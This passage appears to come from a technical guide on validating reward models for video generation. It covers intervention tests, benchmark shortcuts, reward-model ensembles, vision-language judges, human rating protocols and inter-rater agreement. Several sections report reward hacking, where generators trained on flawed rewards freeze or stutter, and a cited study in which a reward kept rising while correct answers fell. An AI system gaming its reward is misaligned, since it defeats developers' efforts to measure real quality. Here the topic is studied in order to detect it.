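VideoReward had the highest average of the reward models, at 73.3%, compared with 96.4% for people. The gap was widest for shuffled clips, which contain the same frames as their anchors. GPT-4.1, a general model that Li and colleagues prompted to score the videos, did no better on these clips, so the weakness is not limited to reward models. Showing the models more frames didn't fix this. VideoReward reached 66.1% on shuffled clips at its best setting, while GPT-4.1 got worse.

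A measure with near-chance accuracy barely detects the flaw. Some measures score flawed clips higher, which is more dangerous in training. VideoScore 1.1 scored the stuttering clip above the smooth one in about 60% of pairs, excluding ties. A generator trained on that score could earn reward by stuttering, and several of the other reward models would barely detect it, since they were near chance on the same pairs.

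The human figures come from a small validation. For each intervention, raters compared 45 altered pairs and eight control pairs that showed the same clip twice. Across all interventions, they recognised all 64 controls as ties and gave the expected answer on 347 of the 360 altered pairs. Even a perfect score on 45 pairs is compatible with a true rate of about 92%. The shuffled clips were also easier for viewers to judge, because Li and colleagues built them from the 1,000 anchors with the most motion. On videos made with fewer generation steps, people scored 84% and the best reward model scored 80.5%, but the sample is too small to show a human advantage.

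Other evidence also suggests that people judge timing better than models do, but the advantage looks less absolute. *What's the Catch?* (2026) tested whether people and vision-language models could detect disruptions such as swapped frames in a single video, without an intact copy for comparison. On 72 clips from each dataset, people were right 75% to 92% of the time, and no model exceeded 70%.

### The generator-identity shortcut

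Published benchmark figures for how often an automatic measure agrees with people can mislead a developer choosing an outside measure, because the benchmarks pair videos from generators of very different quality. In the benchmark that Liu and colleagues built for VideoReward, the generator Kling 1.5 wins 81% of its comparisons and EasyAnimate v4 wins 17%. A measure could therefore score well by recognising each generator's style, without assessing the videos.

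Li and colleagues measured how well this shortcut predicts human choices. For each pair of videos, they predicted that people would prefer the one whose generator had won more often against the other generator in the rest of the data. The rule uses only the generators' names. It matched the human choice in 77.4% of pairs on VideoReward's own benchmark, 74.1% on a second and 78.2% on a third. VideoReward, which processes the videos, matched it in 73.2%, 69.9% and 50.6% of the same pairs.

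During training, both clips in a comparison often come from the same checkpoint, so this shortcut doesn't help. A measure that gets its benchmark accuracy from the shortcut could be close to useless as a check. VideoReward may partly rely on it. On the third benchmark, it scored the two generators that had appeared in its training data too high and the two that had not too low. With four generators, though, that pattern would arise by chance one time in eight.

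Benchmark rankings also did not predict which reward models could detect shuffled frames. The rank correlations for five benchmarks ranged from −0.15 to 0.37. With nine models, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected.

### Interventions as a routine check

Li and colleagues favour automation because the way each pair of clips is constructed determines its label. People need to validate each intervention only once, to confirm that viewers notice the change. A developer can then shuffle or degrade clips from any new checkpoint and test whether the reward model still prefers the originals. This tests the reward model on the generator's latest output at almost no cost, which a fixed benchmark cannot do.

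Developers can also train a reward model to correct a known weakness. Li and colleagues trained two reward models on 160,000 intervention pairs, and their accuracy on shuffled clips rose to 84.9% and 89.5%. People preferred the generators trained with these reward models to one trained with VideoReward.

However, results from the same two models show that a high score on known flaws guarantees little beyond those flaws. Both models averaged above 96% on the eight interventions, level with the human raters. The test pairs used new prompts but the same eight interventions as in training, so these scores don't show whether the models would detect other flaws. On VideoReward's benchmark of ordinary human preferences, the two models agreed with people on only 71.5% and 73.3% of pairs, about the same as VideoReward. Interventions test only for failures that someone has thought of, and optimisation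 tends to produce others.

A validation may also stop holding partway through a training run. Li and colleagues' raters judged clips from a competent generator. If training makes the clips nearly motionless, shuffling them changes almost nothing, and the original is no longer visibly better. The reward model would then appear to fail, even though people couldn't pick out the original either. Raters should recheck a few intervention pairs whenever training has changed what the clips are like.

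### Ensembles of reward models

Another inexpensive option is an ensemble, a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines. When the models disagree about a video, at least one of them must be wrong, so the developer can detect that error without having anyone watch the video.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, made the case with language models, using the design of Gao and colleagues' experiments. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. Besides averaging the scores, they tried taking the lowest one and subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

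score = mean − λ · variance

Suppose four members give an answer 2 points and the fifth gives it 7. The mean is 3. One cautious rule uses the lowest score, 2, and the other subtracts λ times the variance from the mean, which gives 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 when λ = 0.5. Either rule keeps one mistaken member from making a bad answer look good. In best-of-n sampling, both rules prevented over-optimization up to n = 12,500, even with a quarter of the training labels flipped at random. In reinforcement learning, they also needed a small KL penalty of 0.01, compared with 0.2 for a single reward model.

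As in Gao and colleagues' work, a gold reward model replaced people as both labeller and final judge. Apart from the random flips, the labels therefore contained no errors that all five ensemble members could learn. But five video reward models fitted to VBench++ scores would all learn the same scoring errors on nearly frozen clips.

Suppose each model's error is the sum of a part that all members share and an independent part of its own, each with a variance of 1. The error of a single model then has variance 2. Averaging five models lowers this to 1 + 1/5 = 1.2, and averaging a hundred lowers it to 1.01, but no number of models lowers it below 1. Disagreement among the members depends only on their independent parts, so it is the same whether the shared error is large or absent. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) derives the limit on averaging in a more general form. *Theoretical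 Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembles of unbiased reward models mitigate reward hacking, but adds that members fine-tuned from one base model may well have correlated errors.

Experiments with language models show the same limit. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles did better when their members differed from pretraining onwards than when they differed only in fine-tuning, but some kinds of reward hacking survived because every member made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the combined verdicts of several evaluators solved more mathematics problems at first. With further training, the reward kept rising while the number of correct answers fell.

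Combining the available judges would not make them reliable on shuffled video, because each is too inaccurate. Even if VideoReward, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B, a third judge that Li and colleagues tested, made completely independent mistakes, a majority vote among them would pick the original only 63% of the time.

### Vision-language judges

General vision-language models are the most serious alternative to human raters, because they can answer the same question and they keep improving. In *AnimationBench* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters identified the intended fault in 62% of test cases with known failures, a related model with 72 billion in 75%, and the newer Qwen3-VL-Max in 84%. GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025, so its poor result on shuffled frames may not indicate much about how current judges perform.

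Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence for such judges. On their 760 pairs, with ties as a third option, GPT-5.5 matched the human majority in 74% of cases on following camera commands, 80% on appearance and 69% on motion. VideoReward matched it in 61% of cases on appearance and 40% on motion. Some of that gap may be due to ties, since VideoReward seldom gives two clips the same score.

They then fine-tuned a smaller judge, also called WorldReward, used it as the reward for training a generator, and compared the result with rival generators on 200 pairs of videos. This is a real check of a reward against people after optimisation, although it happened only once. WorldReward, GPT-5.5 and the human raters all preferred the newly trained generator. The table shows its lead over the stronger rival, in percentage points:

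| Judge | Following commands | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| WorldReward (the training reward) | 4.9 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 20.8 |
| People | 5.0 | 23.7 |

The training reward overestimated the gain in visual quality by about 5 points, and GPT-5.5 underestimated it by about 3. With 200 pairs, both differences could be due to chance. A developer who had used only GPT-5.5 would have reached the right conclusion.

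GPT-5.5 agreed with the raters on 69% of individual judgments about commands and 72% about visual quality. Such a judge can make many mistakes about single pairs and still rank two generators correctly, as long as the mistakes do not favour one generator. Optimisation can break this condition because it selects for videos that benefit from a judge's mistakes. GPT-5.5 was also not fully independent of the reward, since Wang and colleagues had used it to audit and correct WorldReward's training labels. A flaw that GPT-5.5 missed in the audit could therefore go undetected by both. The human votes show that this did not happen on a large scale here.

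Tools and stricter rules can make a judge harder to fool. *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways in which bad generated videos of robot tasks earned high scores: hiding defects behind blur or shadow, barely moving, simplifying the background, and appearing to follow the prompt while breaking physical laws. The paper's judge describes the video before it reads the instruction, so that it does not report what was supposed to happen. It then re-examines doubtful frames with a motion tracker and gives zero reward if the task failed or the essential part cannot be seen.

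Their judge gave a positive reward to 48 of 60 clips that showed a failure or hid the outcome when it ran without the zero-reward rule, and to none when it ran with the rule. With a different underlying model, the rule cut the count from 51 to 3. VideoReward gave all 60 a positive reward, but that comparison is hardly fair, because a score on a scale from 0 to 1 is positive for nearly any video. The labels for the 60 clips were also automatic, and the team had refined the judge through 16 versions on the same clips. The results therefore show that a judge can be refined to reject known kinds of failure. Whether its verdicts would still agree with human judgment after a generator had trained on them for a long time is untested.

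### Dividing the work

The premise that automatic measures share the reward's errors is true of many of them, but not of all measures or all errors. HPSv3 registered LoGo's loss of quality when VideoReward did not, and a simple count of moving videos would have exposed the decline in Su and colleagues' runs. It therefore makes sense to run several unlike measures at every checkpoint and keep people for what these cannot settle:

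| Automatic check | What it can screen for continuously | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic degree, sharpness, colour and variety | Clips that become still, blurred, grey or alike | Whether a moderate change makes the videos worse |
| Reprojection error | Objects that shift or vanish in static scenes | Moving subjects and stylised images |
| Intervention pairs made from current clips | A reward model that no longer registers a known flaw | Unlisted flaws, and whether viewers notice each intervention |
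| Disagreement within an ensemble | Clips on which reward models make different errors | Errors that all members share |
| A vision-language judge not used in training | Large differences between checkpoints | How well the judge agrees with people on current clips |

A problem flagged by any of these checks is worth investigating, but if none of them flags anything, that is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because they may all have missed the same flaw. People should therefore see a random sample of clips from each checkpoint they review, not just the flagged ones. They should compare these with clips from an earlier checkpoint and say which they prefer, which they can do even if nobody has identified the flaw beforehand.

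Developers also have to keep some measures out of training. Adding a good check to the reward may improve the generator, as HPSv3 seems to have done in LoGo. But the developer then needs a new check that was not used in training, and the number of automatic measures with different errors is limited.

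## How to ask people about video consistency

When viewers choose between two clips, their votes can reveal a fault that nobody predicted, but not what the fault was. A clip may lose because a face changed, the walls bent or nothing moved. Developers who trained a generator on a consistency reward need to know which, because a changing face means the reward failed to make the video consistent, whereas a motionless clip may score well on consistency and still be a bad video. To find out, they have to break consistency into questions that viewers can answer by watching.

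### The parts of consistency

| Part | What should stay the same | What may change without being a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Subject identity | Face, build, clothing, markings | Pose, expression, viewing angle |
| Background | The objects and colours behind the subject | Things that enter or leave as the camera moves |
| Flicker | Fine texture and brightness from frame to frame | Firelight, rippling water |
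| Scene geometry | The shape and position of fixed objects | Apparent size, as the camera approaches |
| Fidelity to the reference image | The recognisable person, object or place | Pose and framing, once the clip is under way |

Different parts of video consistency can fail separately. For example, a dog can keep its markings while the fence behind it bends, and the fence can shimmer without bending. Published studies still tend to combine several parts in one question. *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proposed a standard protocol called T2VHE (Text-to-Video Human Evaluation), in which raters judge temporal quality by answering "Which video has better consistency and less flickering over time?" The instructions tell them to consider whether the subject and background keep their appearance and whether fine details stay steady.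 If one clip flickers and the other changes the subject's face, the rater has to decide which fault matters more, and the vote does not record the reason.

*WorldAlign* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) divides consistency differently. Its reward for image-to-video generators treats the fixed surroundings and the moving subject separately, as did the questions in its human study. Static consistency means that the surroundings keep a coherent shape throughout the clip. Dynamic consistency means that the subject moves plausibly and keeps its appearance. The division makes sense because rigid geometry applies to walls but not to a walking bear. But dynamic consistency still combines plausible motion with stable appearance, and these conflict when a subject barely moves, because a frozen bear keeps its appearance perfectly but does not move plausibly.

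Fidelity to a reference image needs a separate question, and annotators need to see the image when they answer it. For *Identity-GRPO* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a project on videos of several people, annotators saw the reference images, the prompt and two videos, and either chose the video that better preserved the people's identities or declared a tie. Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority decided. However, annotators were also instructed to consider visual quality and the match with the prompt, so they may sometimes have chosen a video because it was sharper.

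Another difficulty is the copy-and-paste problem, Meng and colleagues' term for when a generator reproduces the reference picture itself instead of showing the same person in a new situation. They reduced it in their training data by creating extra reference images from other angles. In image-to-video generation, the reference is usually the first frame, so the clip starts as a near copy and a rater learns little from the opening. Comparing the reference with the end of the clip is more informative, because the subject has had time to turn, move or change.

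### Why a nearly still clip wins

Almost every aspect of consistency is easier to achieve when nothing in the video moves. The earlier examples of this problem came from automatic scores, and He and colleagues show in detail how it arises in training. They trained the same 5-billion-parameter generator with several versions of their reward. One version measured a reprojection error like LoGo's over the whole frame, so it also penalised a subject's legitimate movement.

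| Reward used in training | Similarity of the subject between frames | Dynamic degree | Clips in which the subject moves as intended | All checklist items passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.922 | 0.63 | 63% | 69.7% |
| Geometric error over the whole frame | 0.968 | 0.24 | 18% | 62.8% |
| The same, plus a reward for camera movement | 0.963 | 0.64 | 22% | 63.2% |
| Full WorldAlign reward | 0.938 | 0.72 | 85% | 78.1% |

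The scores in the last two columns come from a vision-language judge, not a person. The full reward used the same kind of checklist in training, so the bottom row probably overstates how well it works. The middle rows are more informative. Training on geometric error made the subject more stable but mostly stopped it from moving. Adding a reward for camera movement brought dynamic degree back to its original level, but the camera was now moving instead of the subject, which moved as intended in only 22% of clips. A rater asked "Which video has more motion?" could miss this problem, so a study should ask about subject motion and camera motion separately.

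Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *McSc*, found that videos with little motion tend to score higher on visual quality. The scores came from a reward model they had trained on human-annotated data, so this is indirect evidence of how people judge videos. When the generator VideoCrafter2 learned from VideoDPO's preferences, its total score on the benchmark VBench rose from 80.4 to 81.9, but its dynamic degree, which measures motion, fell from 42.5 to 32.6. Yang and colleagues brought dynamic degree back to 43.3 by giving less weight to preferred videos that had less motion than the rejected ones. In their human evaluation, on 100 groups of videos, they asked about motion separately from visual quality, instruction following and overall preference.

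Raters need a separate question about motion, and its wording also matters. T2VHE's raters choose the video whose motions are "more natural, smooth, and consistent with physical laws". A nearly still clip could win, because a slow camera drift is smooth and breaks no physical law. Zhang and colleagues partly prevent this by telling raters to consider whether the activity is sufficient and appropriate. The right amount of movement depends on the prompt, and for a sleeping cat it is almost none. It is safer to ask whether the subject does what the prompt describes.

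### Pairs, ratings and checklists

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 89 papers on video generation published since 2016. Forty-four of them used only automatic measures. Nearly 70% of the rest had people choose among two or more videos, and 17 used three- or five-point scales, so a few papers must have used both. Ten studies asked only for an overall preference, while some asked about as many as 16 qualities.

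Changes in raters' strictness distort paired choices less than they distort ratings, so paired choices are suitable for checking for drift. However, raters pick a winner even when both clips are bad, so a win rate cannot be used to detect a growing share of unusable clips.

*EmoReward* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows what rating videos one at a time can hide. In the study, 18 participants rated clips for 30 prompts from three versions of a generator. They marked each clip Bad, Normal or Good on emotional fidelity, temporal coherence and visual quality, giving 540 ratings per version on each criterion. The first version had no reward training. The second was trained on a general video reward with SAGE-GRPO, the method introduced in *Manifold-Aware Exploration*. The third was trained on both that reward and the project's own.

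Training on the general reward moved ratings towards both ends of the scale. For emotional fidelity, Good ratings rose from 234 to 286 and Bad ratings from 118 to 170. Both rose by 52, so there was no net gain if a Bad rating cancels a Good one. For temporal coherence, Good ratings rose from 38.7% to 51.5% and Bad ratings from 23.5% to 28.9%. Reporting only the Good ratings would have hidden the increase in Bad ones. With the project's own reward added, temporal coherence reached 54.3% Good and 20.2% Bad. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their totals don't show how the study recruited participants, in what order they saw the clips or whether they knew which version had made them, so the small gain in Good ratings over the version trained on the general reward alone deserves little weight.

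Ratings also use a rater's time well. For *WorldReasonBench* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether generated videos continue a scene correctly, 15 trained annotators rated videos from 1 to 5 on reasoning quality, temporal consistency and visual aesthetics. The team sampled eight videos for each test case. Eight videos form 28 pairs, and the team derived preferences from the ratings instead of showing anyone each pair. They combined the ratings as

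S = 0.4 · reasoning + 0.3 · consistency + 0.3 · aesthetics

and treated a difference below 0.1 as a tie. The formula can reverse the answer to a question about consistency. A video rated 5, 2 and 5 gets 4.1, and one rated 4, 5 and 2 gets 3.7, so the first wins although it is three points less consistent. Wu and colleagues wanted a measure of overall quality, for which such a trade may be reasonable. A developer who is checking a consistency reward should compare it with the consistency ratings alone.

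Yes/no checklists are the most specific format. He et al. had a language model write a checklist for each image and prompt. For a video of a brown bear walking, one item was whether the bear moved its body or limbs, regardless of camera movement. The others covered its gait and contact with the ground, its anatomy, and the colour and texture of its fur. A vision-language model answered these questions during training, but people could answer them just as well, and a "no" shows where the fault is.

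The total number of "yes" answers is less useful than the results for each item, so developers should report the items separately. When training made the subjects stop moving, the share of clips that passed the movement item fell by 45 points, but the share of all items passed fell by only 7. If every list has four items, like the bear's, the pass rate on the other three rose from about 72% to 78%, because a frozen bear keeps its anatomy and its fur. Developers also cannot rely on a checklist alone, because it covers only the faults that its writer expected.

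These differences suggest comparing pairs of clips for preference and for the parts of consistency, where small differences matter. For motion, they suggest asking a yes/no question about each clip, because the main concern is whether anything happens at all.

### What to do with ties

If raters must pick a side, they will guess when they see no difference, and these guesses pull the win rate towards 50%. If they may declare a tie, developers have to decide how to count it. Some drop ties, and others give half a vote to each side. Zhang and colleagues use the Rao-Kupper model, an extension of Bradley-Terry from 1967 that VideoReward also uses. Each generator, or in a check each checkpoint, has a positive strength p:

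P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + θp_j)

P(tie) = p_i p_j (θ² − 1) / ((p_i + θp_j)(θp_i + p_j))

The logarithm of θ is the smallest difference in log strength that raters can notice. At θ = 1, its minimum, ties never occur and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

Suppose that, out of 100 votes, the new checkpoint gets 45, the old one gets 30 and 25 are ties. If the old checkpoint's strength is set to 1, fitting the model to the votes gives a strength of 1.38 for the new one and a θ of 1.69. Setting θ to 1 then gives the new checkpoint a predicted win rate of 1.38 / 2.38, or 58%. Dropping the ties gives 60%, and splitting them gives 57.5%. The choice of rule matters little here but more when ties are common. A developer who changes the rule between rounds can create an apparent trend.

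With only two checkpoints, the model fits any set of votes exactly, so a developer cannot use the votes to test it. The model is more useful when the developer has compared many checkpoints unevenly. A checkpoint that faced mostly strong opponents will have a low win rate even if it is good, and the model corrects for this by estimating all the strengths together.

### Training the raters

Only eight of the papers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues gave instructions or examples to raters the researchers had recruited themselves. Only two measured how well raters agreed with one another as a quality check.

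In T2VHE's own short training, raters read two or three aspects to consider for each question, each with an example and an explanation of the right choice. Zhang and colleagues compared trained and untrained laboratory recruits with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each group judged 2,000 pairs of videos from five generators on six questions. On temporal quality, the untrained recruits ranked the generator Latte last, while the Turk workers ranked VideoCrafter2 last. The trained recruits produced the same rankings as the Turk workers on all six questions and agreed with one another more than the untrained recruits did.

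However, the Turk workers had received the same training, so the matching rankings show that both groups had learned to interpret the questions in the same way. That is useful for a check that different people will repeat months later, but it doesn't show that ordinary viewers care about the same things. Someone who has just studied examples of flicker will probably notice flicker that other viewers would ignore. T2VHE increases this influence on its preference question by instructing raters to consider the five earlier qualities. If the preference question is meant to reveal faults that nobody listed, raters should answer it before any questions about consistency.

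### When one impression decides every answer

Even when questions are well separated, raters may not judge each quality separately. Li and colleagues found this when they validated an IsoVRBench intervention that keeps 8 or 12 frames of a clip and regenerates the motion between them. The intervention should change the motion but not how each frame looks. Yet when raters judged visual quality from whole videos, they preferred the original in 17 of the 20 pairs where they expressed a preference. When they judged still frames from the same material, they preferred the original in none of 17 pairs.

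Li and colleagues then ran a larger comparison of stills, using one pair from each of 45 clips, taken where the original and altered versions differed most. Raters called 41 of these pairs equal and split three to one on the other four. The regenerated frames therefore looked about as good as the originals, and the poor motion had lowered the raters' opinion of the picture.

The same thing may have happened in the WorldAlign study. He and colleagues drew 20 images with prompts from their test set and compared the generator trained on their reward with five alternatives: the original generator and four versions trained with other methods. Both videos in a pair came from the same image, prompt and random seed. Three raters judged each of the 100 pairs without knowing which method had made which video, so there were 300 judgments on each of three questions:

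| Question | WorldAlign preferred | Tie | Alternative preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static consistency | 71.3% | 17.7% | 11.0% |
| Dynamic consistency | 75.0% | 14.0% | 11.0% |
| Overall preference | 76.0% | 12.7% | 11.3% |

The three results are close together, which could mean that WorldAlign improved everything or that raters formed one opinion and repeated it. The comparison with Epipolar-DPO, a method that trains on pairs ranked by geometric error, favours the second explanation. Across the full test set, Epipolar-DPO's videos had lower geometric errors in the fixed surroundings than WorldAlign's on both automatic measures. They also moved much less, with a dynamic degree of 0.33 against 0.74. Stiller videos should do well on static consistency, but raters preferred WorldAlign on that question in 73% of judgments and Epipolar-DPO in only 8%.

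The raters may have seen distortions that the geometric measures missed, and with only 20 images, chance may have affected the result. They may also have rated the walls in livelier videos as more stable because they preferred those videos overall. A pair with a known answer could distinguish these explanations, such as an ordinary video and a clip that repeats its first frame. The repeated frame's background cannot be less stable, so a rater who picks the moving video on background stability is judging by general impression.

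### A complete check for an image-to-video reward

These studies supply most of the parts of a full check, but none combines them all. Suppose a team has trained an image-to-video generator on a reward for consistency with the reference image and wants to check the latest checkpoint. The counts below are illustrative.

**Images and prompts.** The team chooses reference images that it did not use in training and takes a fixed share from each of several groups: people, animals, vehicles, indoor and outdoor scenes, and drawings or paintings. The shares are fixed because Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking of similarly strong generators could change from one category of prompt to another. Most of the images should contain something that can move and enough background to judge. He and colleagues kept photographs in which the subject filled 15% to 40% of the frame. For each photograph,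 they wrote one sentence about the camera and one about the subject's action. A few prompts should call for almost no movement, so that raters do not learn to reward motion for its own sake.

**Checkpoints.** For 150 images, the current checkpoint and the starting generator each make one clip from the same prompt and seed. For another 150, the team compares the current checkpoint with the last one that passed a check. The first comparison measures the total effect of training, and the second can reveal a recent decline even when the new clips are still better than the starting generator's. The team does not pick the best of several clips for either side, because the result would then include the effect of selection.

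To measure the agreement rate, the team uses the current checkpoint to make two clips with different seeds for each of 1,000 images. The reward model scores every clip, and people judge 200 of the pairs. The team also includes its fixed anchor pairs from earlier rounds.

**Confident pairs.** Of those 200 pairs, 100 come from the 20% of all pairs with the largest reward gaps. In GRPO, the clips whose rewards are furthest from the group average change the generator most, so mistakes on these pairs do the most damage. These pairs are also the most informative, since a disagreement about nearly equal videos means little. With a gap of 2, a perfectly calibrated reward model should agree with people 88% of the time, so repeated disagreements suggest that the generator has learned to produce a feature that raises the reward without pleasing viewers.

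The other 100 pairs are a random sample from the remaining four fifths. They are needed because a reward model that misses a fault may give nearly equal scores to a clip with the fault and a clip without it, and such a pair would rarely be among the confident ones.

**Reweighting.** Confident pairs make up half of the sample but only a fifth of all the pairs, so the team has to weight the two groups by their true shares:

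agreement rate = 0.2 × (rate on confident pairs) + 0.8 × (rate on other pairs)

If people agree with the reward model on 70% of the confident pairs and 60% of the others, the weighted estimate of overall agreement is 62%, compared with a raw average of 65%. Because of the weighting, these 200 pairs estimate the overall rate only about as precisely as 147 pairs chosen at random, but they give a much better estimate for the confident pairs. The team should report that estimate separately and compare it with the results for pairs that had similar gaps at earlier checkpoints.

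**Presentation.** Software randomly places the clips on the left or right for each rater and shuffles the order of the pairs, as Li and colleagues did when comparing trained generators. Raters see no file names or checkpoint numbers. Both clips appear at the same height, without cropping. Over the whole round, the left and right clips should win about equally often. A clear imbalance suggests inattentive raters or a software fault.

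**Controls.** Each rater sees ten pairs in which both sides show the same clip, like the controls in IsoVRBench. A rater who always declares a tie would pass this test, so each rater also sees a few pairs with an obvious difference, such as a clip and a version with its segments shuffled. A few more pairs compare a moving clip with its first frame repeated, to test whether the rater judges stability separately from movement. The team decides in advance how many errors disqualify a rater, because a rule chosen after seeing the results could favour the new checkpoint.

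The clips play one after the other at normal speed, and the rater can answer only after both have finished. The preference question comes first, after a single viewing, because most viewers watch a video only once. For the later questions, the rater may replay either clip as often as needed but may not pause or slow it down. Pausing or slowing the clips would reveal faults that nobody notices in ordinary viewing, and careful raters would find more of them than hurried ones. The reference image stays on screen during the later questions.

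**Questions.** Raters answer in this order:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Which video do you prefer? | Left, right, no preference |
| Does the main subject do what the prompt describes? Ignore movement of the camera. | Yes or no for each video |
| Does the camera move as the prompt describes? | Yes or no for each video |
| In which video does the subject stay more recognisably the same from start to finish? Ignore changes in pose and angle. | Left, right, no difference |
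| Look at the last second of each video. In which one is the subject more like the subject of the reference image? | Left, right, no difference |
| In which video do the objects and colours in the background change less? Ignore things that the camera moves past. | Left, right, no difference |
| In which video do walls, floors and other fixed objects keep their shape and place better? | Left, right, no difference, cannot tell |
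| In which video do fine details flicker less? | Left, right, no difference |

For images with no distinct subject, the identity and reference questions need to be about the place instead. Answering eight questions on every pair would tire the raters, so the team can use all eight for comparisons between checkpoints and ask only about preference, the subject's movement and the reference image on the other pairs.

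A study should first compare the reward model's choices with people's answers about the reference image, because its scores are supposed to predict those answers. If the choices match those answers but not people's preferences, the model is measuring fidelity correctly, but fidelity alone is a poor target for training. If the choices match neither, the problem is in the reward model.

A gain in consistency is meaningful only when read together with the answers about movement. Suppose the new checkpoint's clips win 65% of the decided votes on subject identity, but the share of clips in which the subject does what the prompt describes has fallen from 80% to 45%. The team can look at the pairs in which both clips passed the movement question. If the new checkpoint wins only half of those, stillness probably accounts for most of its advantage. This comparison is imperfect because the prompts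 on which the new checkpoint still produces movement may be the easy ones. That selection problem doesn't affect the fall from 80% to 45%, which is reason enough to examine the clips before training continues.

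## What disagreement between raters does to a check

Two careful viewers can watch the same clips, read the same question and choose different videos. A reward model cannot agree with both, so disagreement between raters lowers the agreement rate even when the reward model makes no mistakes. This disagreement also makes a real decline in the reward model look smaller than it is. Developers can correct for part of this if they know how often raters agree with each other.

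### Raw agreement and Fleiss' kappa

Raw agreement is the chance that two raters who judged the same pair of videos chose the same one, averaged over all pairs. Suppose three raters judge ten pairs. On four pairs, all three make the same choice. On the other six, they split two to one, so only one of the three possible pairings of raters agrees. Raw agreement is (4 × 1 + 6 × 1/3) / 10, or 60%.

Raters would reach some of that agreement by guessing. Fleiss' kappa removes this part:

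κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P is the raw agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, which is the sum of the answers' squared shares. If the 30 votes divide evenly between the new checkpoint and the old one, P_e is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and κ is 0.2.

Suppose the new checkpoint wins all ten pairs, four of them unanimously and six by two votes to one. Raw agreement is still 60%, but the new checkpoint has 24 of the 30 votes, so P_e is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and κ is −0.25. The raters plainly favour the new checkpoint, but κ is low because one answer dominates. Developers should report raw agreement, κ and the share of each answer.

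### How far raters agree about generated video

In the IsoVRBench project, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the same generator with three different reward models. Each version made one clip for each of 80 prompts, which gave 80 comparisons per pair of versions and 240 in all. People judged all 240 in each of three passes, with a new random order and new left and right positions each time. Raw agreement between passes was 59.4%, and κ was 0.18. That agreement rate implies that the same video was chosen in all three passes in 94 comparisons, whereas coin flips would give 60. Agreement ranged from 55.8% to 63.3% across the pairs of versions and was lowest for the pair with the closest win rates.

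He, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *VideoScore*, trained 20 raters to mark videos as bad, average or good, and measured their agreement in trial rounds. The second trial, on 100 videos, shows how far the two measures can diverge:

| Aspect | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 78.7% | 0.09 |
| Temporal consistency | 69.9% | 0.56 |
| Amount of motion | 91.3% | 0.57 |
| Match with the prompt | 57.0% | 0.13 |
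| Factual consistency | 72.7% | −0.09 |

In this trial, κ was below 0.1 for only two of the five aspects, and raters gave the same mark more than 70% of the time on both. Later work cites the low κ as evidence that rating scales produce very poor agreement, but κ was probably low because most videos got the same mark, which makes chance agreement high. The formula for κ implies that raters would have agreed on visual quality about 77% of the time by chance.

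In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had five annotators label videos in two ways. Agreement was 77.3% (κ = 0.49) when the annotators passed or failed one video at a time, and 54.7% (κ = 0.35) when they chose between two videos.

Yes/no checklists can also produce high raw agreement. For *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained, selected and inspected their annotators. They report 89.3% consistency on questions such as whether the movement is smooth, but give no kappa. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, 89.3% would correspond to a kappa of 0.79. If 90% of the answers were "yes", kappa would be only 0.41. The answers were uneven to some degree, because the team had to rebalance them before using them for training.

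Studies with ratings from 1 to 5 often report Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can give partial credit when raters nearly agree, as with a 3 and a 4. *VideoScore2* (2025) reports alphas of 0.78 to 0.92 for trained annotators in trials of 30 videos. These figures are not comparable with a kappa for forced choices between two videos, where raters who pick different videos get no partial credit.

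### Why close pairs divide raters

Raters in the IsoVRBench project nearly always gave the expected answer on clips with a built-in defect, so the low agreement on the trained generators comes mainly from how similar the videos looked. A shuffled clip is visibly broken, but the three trained generators had the same starting point and differed only in 300 steps of training. Raters also had to make a choice in every comparison, so those who saw no difference had to guess.

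Under the Bradley-Terry formula, two raters agree less often when the videos are closer in quality. If the true gap is 3 points, 95% of people choose the better video and two raters agree 91% of the time. With a gap of 0.5, those figures fall to 62% and 53%. Taste also matters more in close pairs, because one clip may be slightly sharper and the other slightly livelier, and viewers weigh those qualities differently.

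Two clips from the same checkpoint are usually a close pair, so a check should expect agreement nearer to 60% than to 90%.

### How disagreement dilutes the agreement rate

Call the video that most people would choose the consensus choice. Let q be the probability that a single rater picks it, and a the probability that the reward model does. The rater and the reward model agree when both pick it or both miss it:

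observed agreement = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

Votes from several raters on the same pairs give an estimate of q. Two raters agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Setting this to 0.594 gives

q = (1 + √(2 × 0.594 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.72

With only 240 comparisons, sampling error alone leaves q anywhere from about 0.66 to 0.76. At 0.72, the formula gives these agreement rates:

| How often the reward model picks the consensus choice | Agreement with single votes | Agreement with the majority of three votes |
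|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72% | 81% |
| 90% | 67% | 74% |
| 80% | 63% | 68% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

If checked against single votes, a perfect reward model would appear to be wrong more than a quarter of the time. A true fall in accuracy from 90% to 80% would appear as a fall from 67% to 63%, because each real point shows up as 2q − 1, or 0.43, of a point, where q is the chance that a single vote is correct. If a team used majority votes in one round and single votes in the next, a reward model whose true accuracy stayed at 90% would seem to drop from 74% to 67%.

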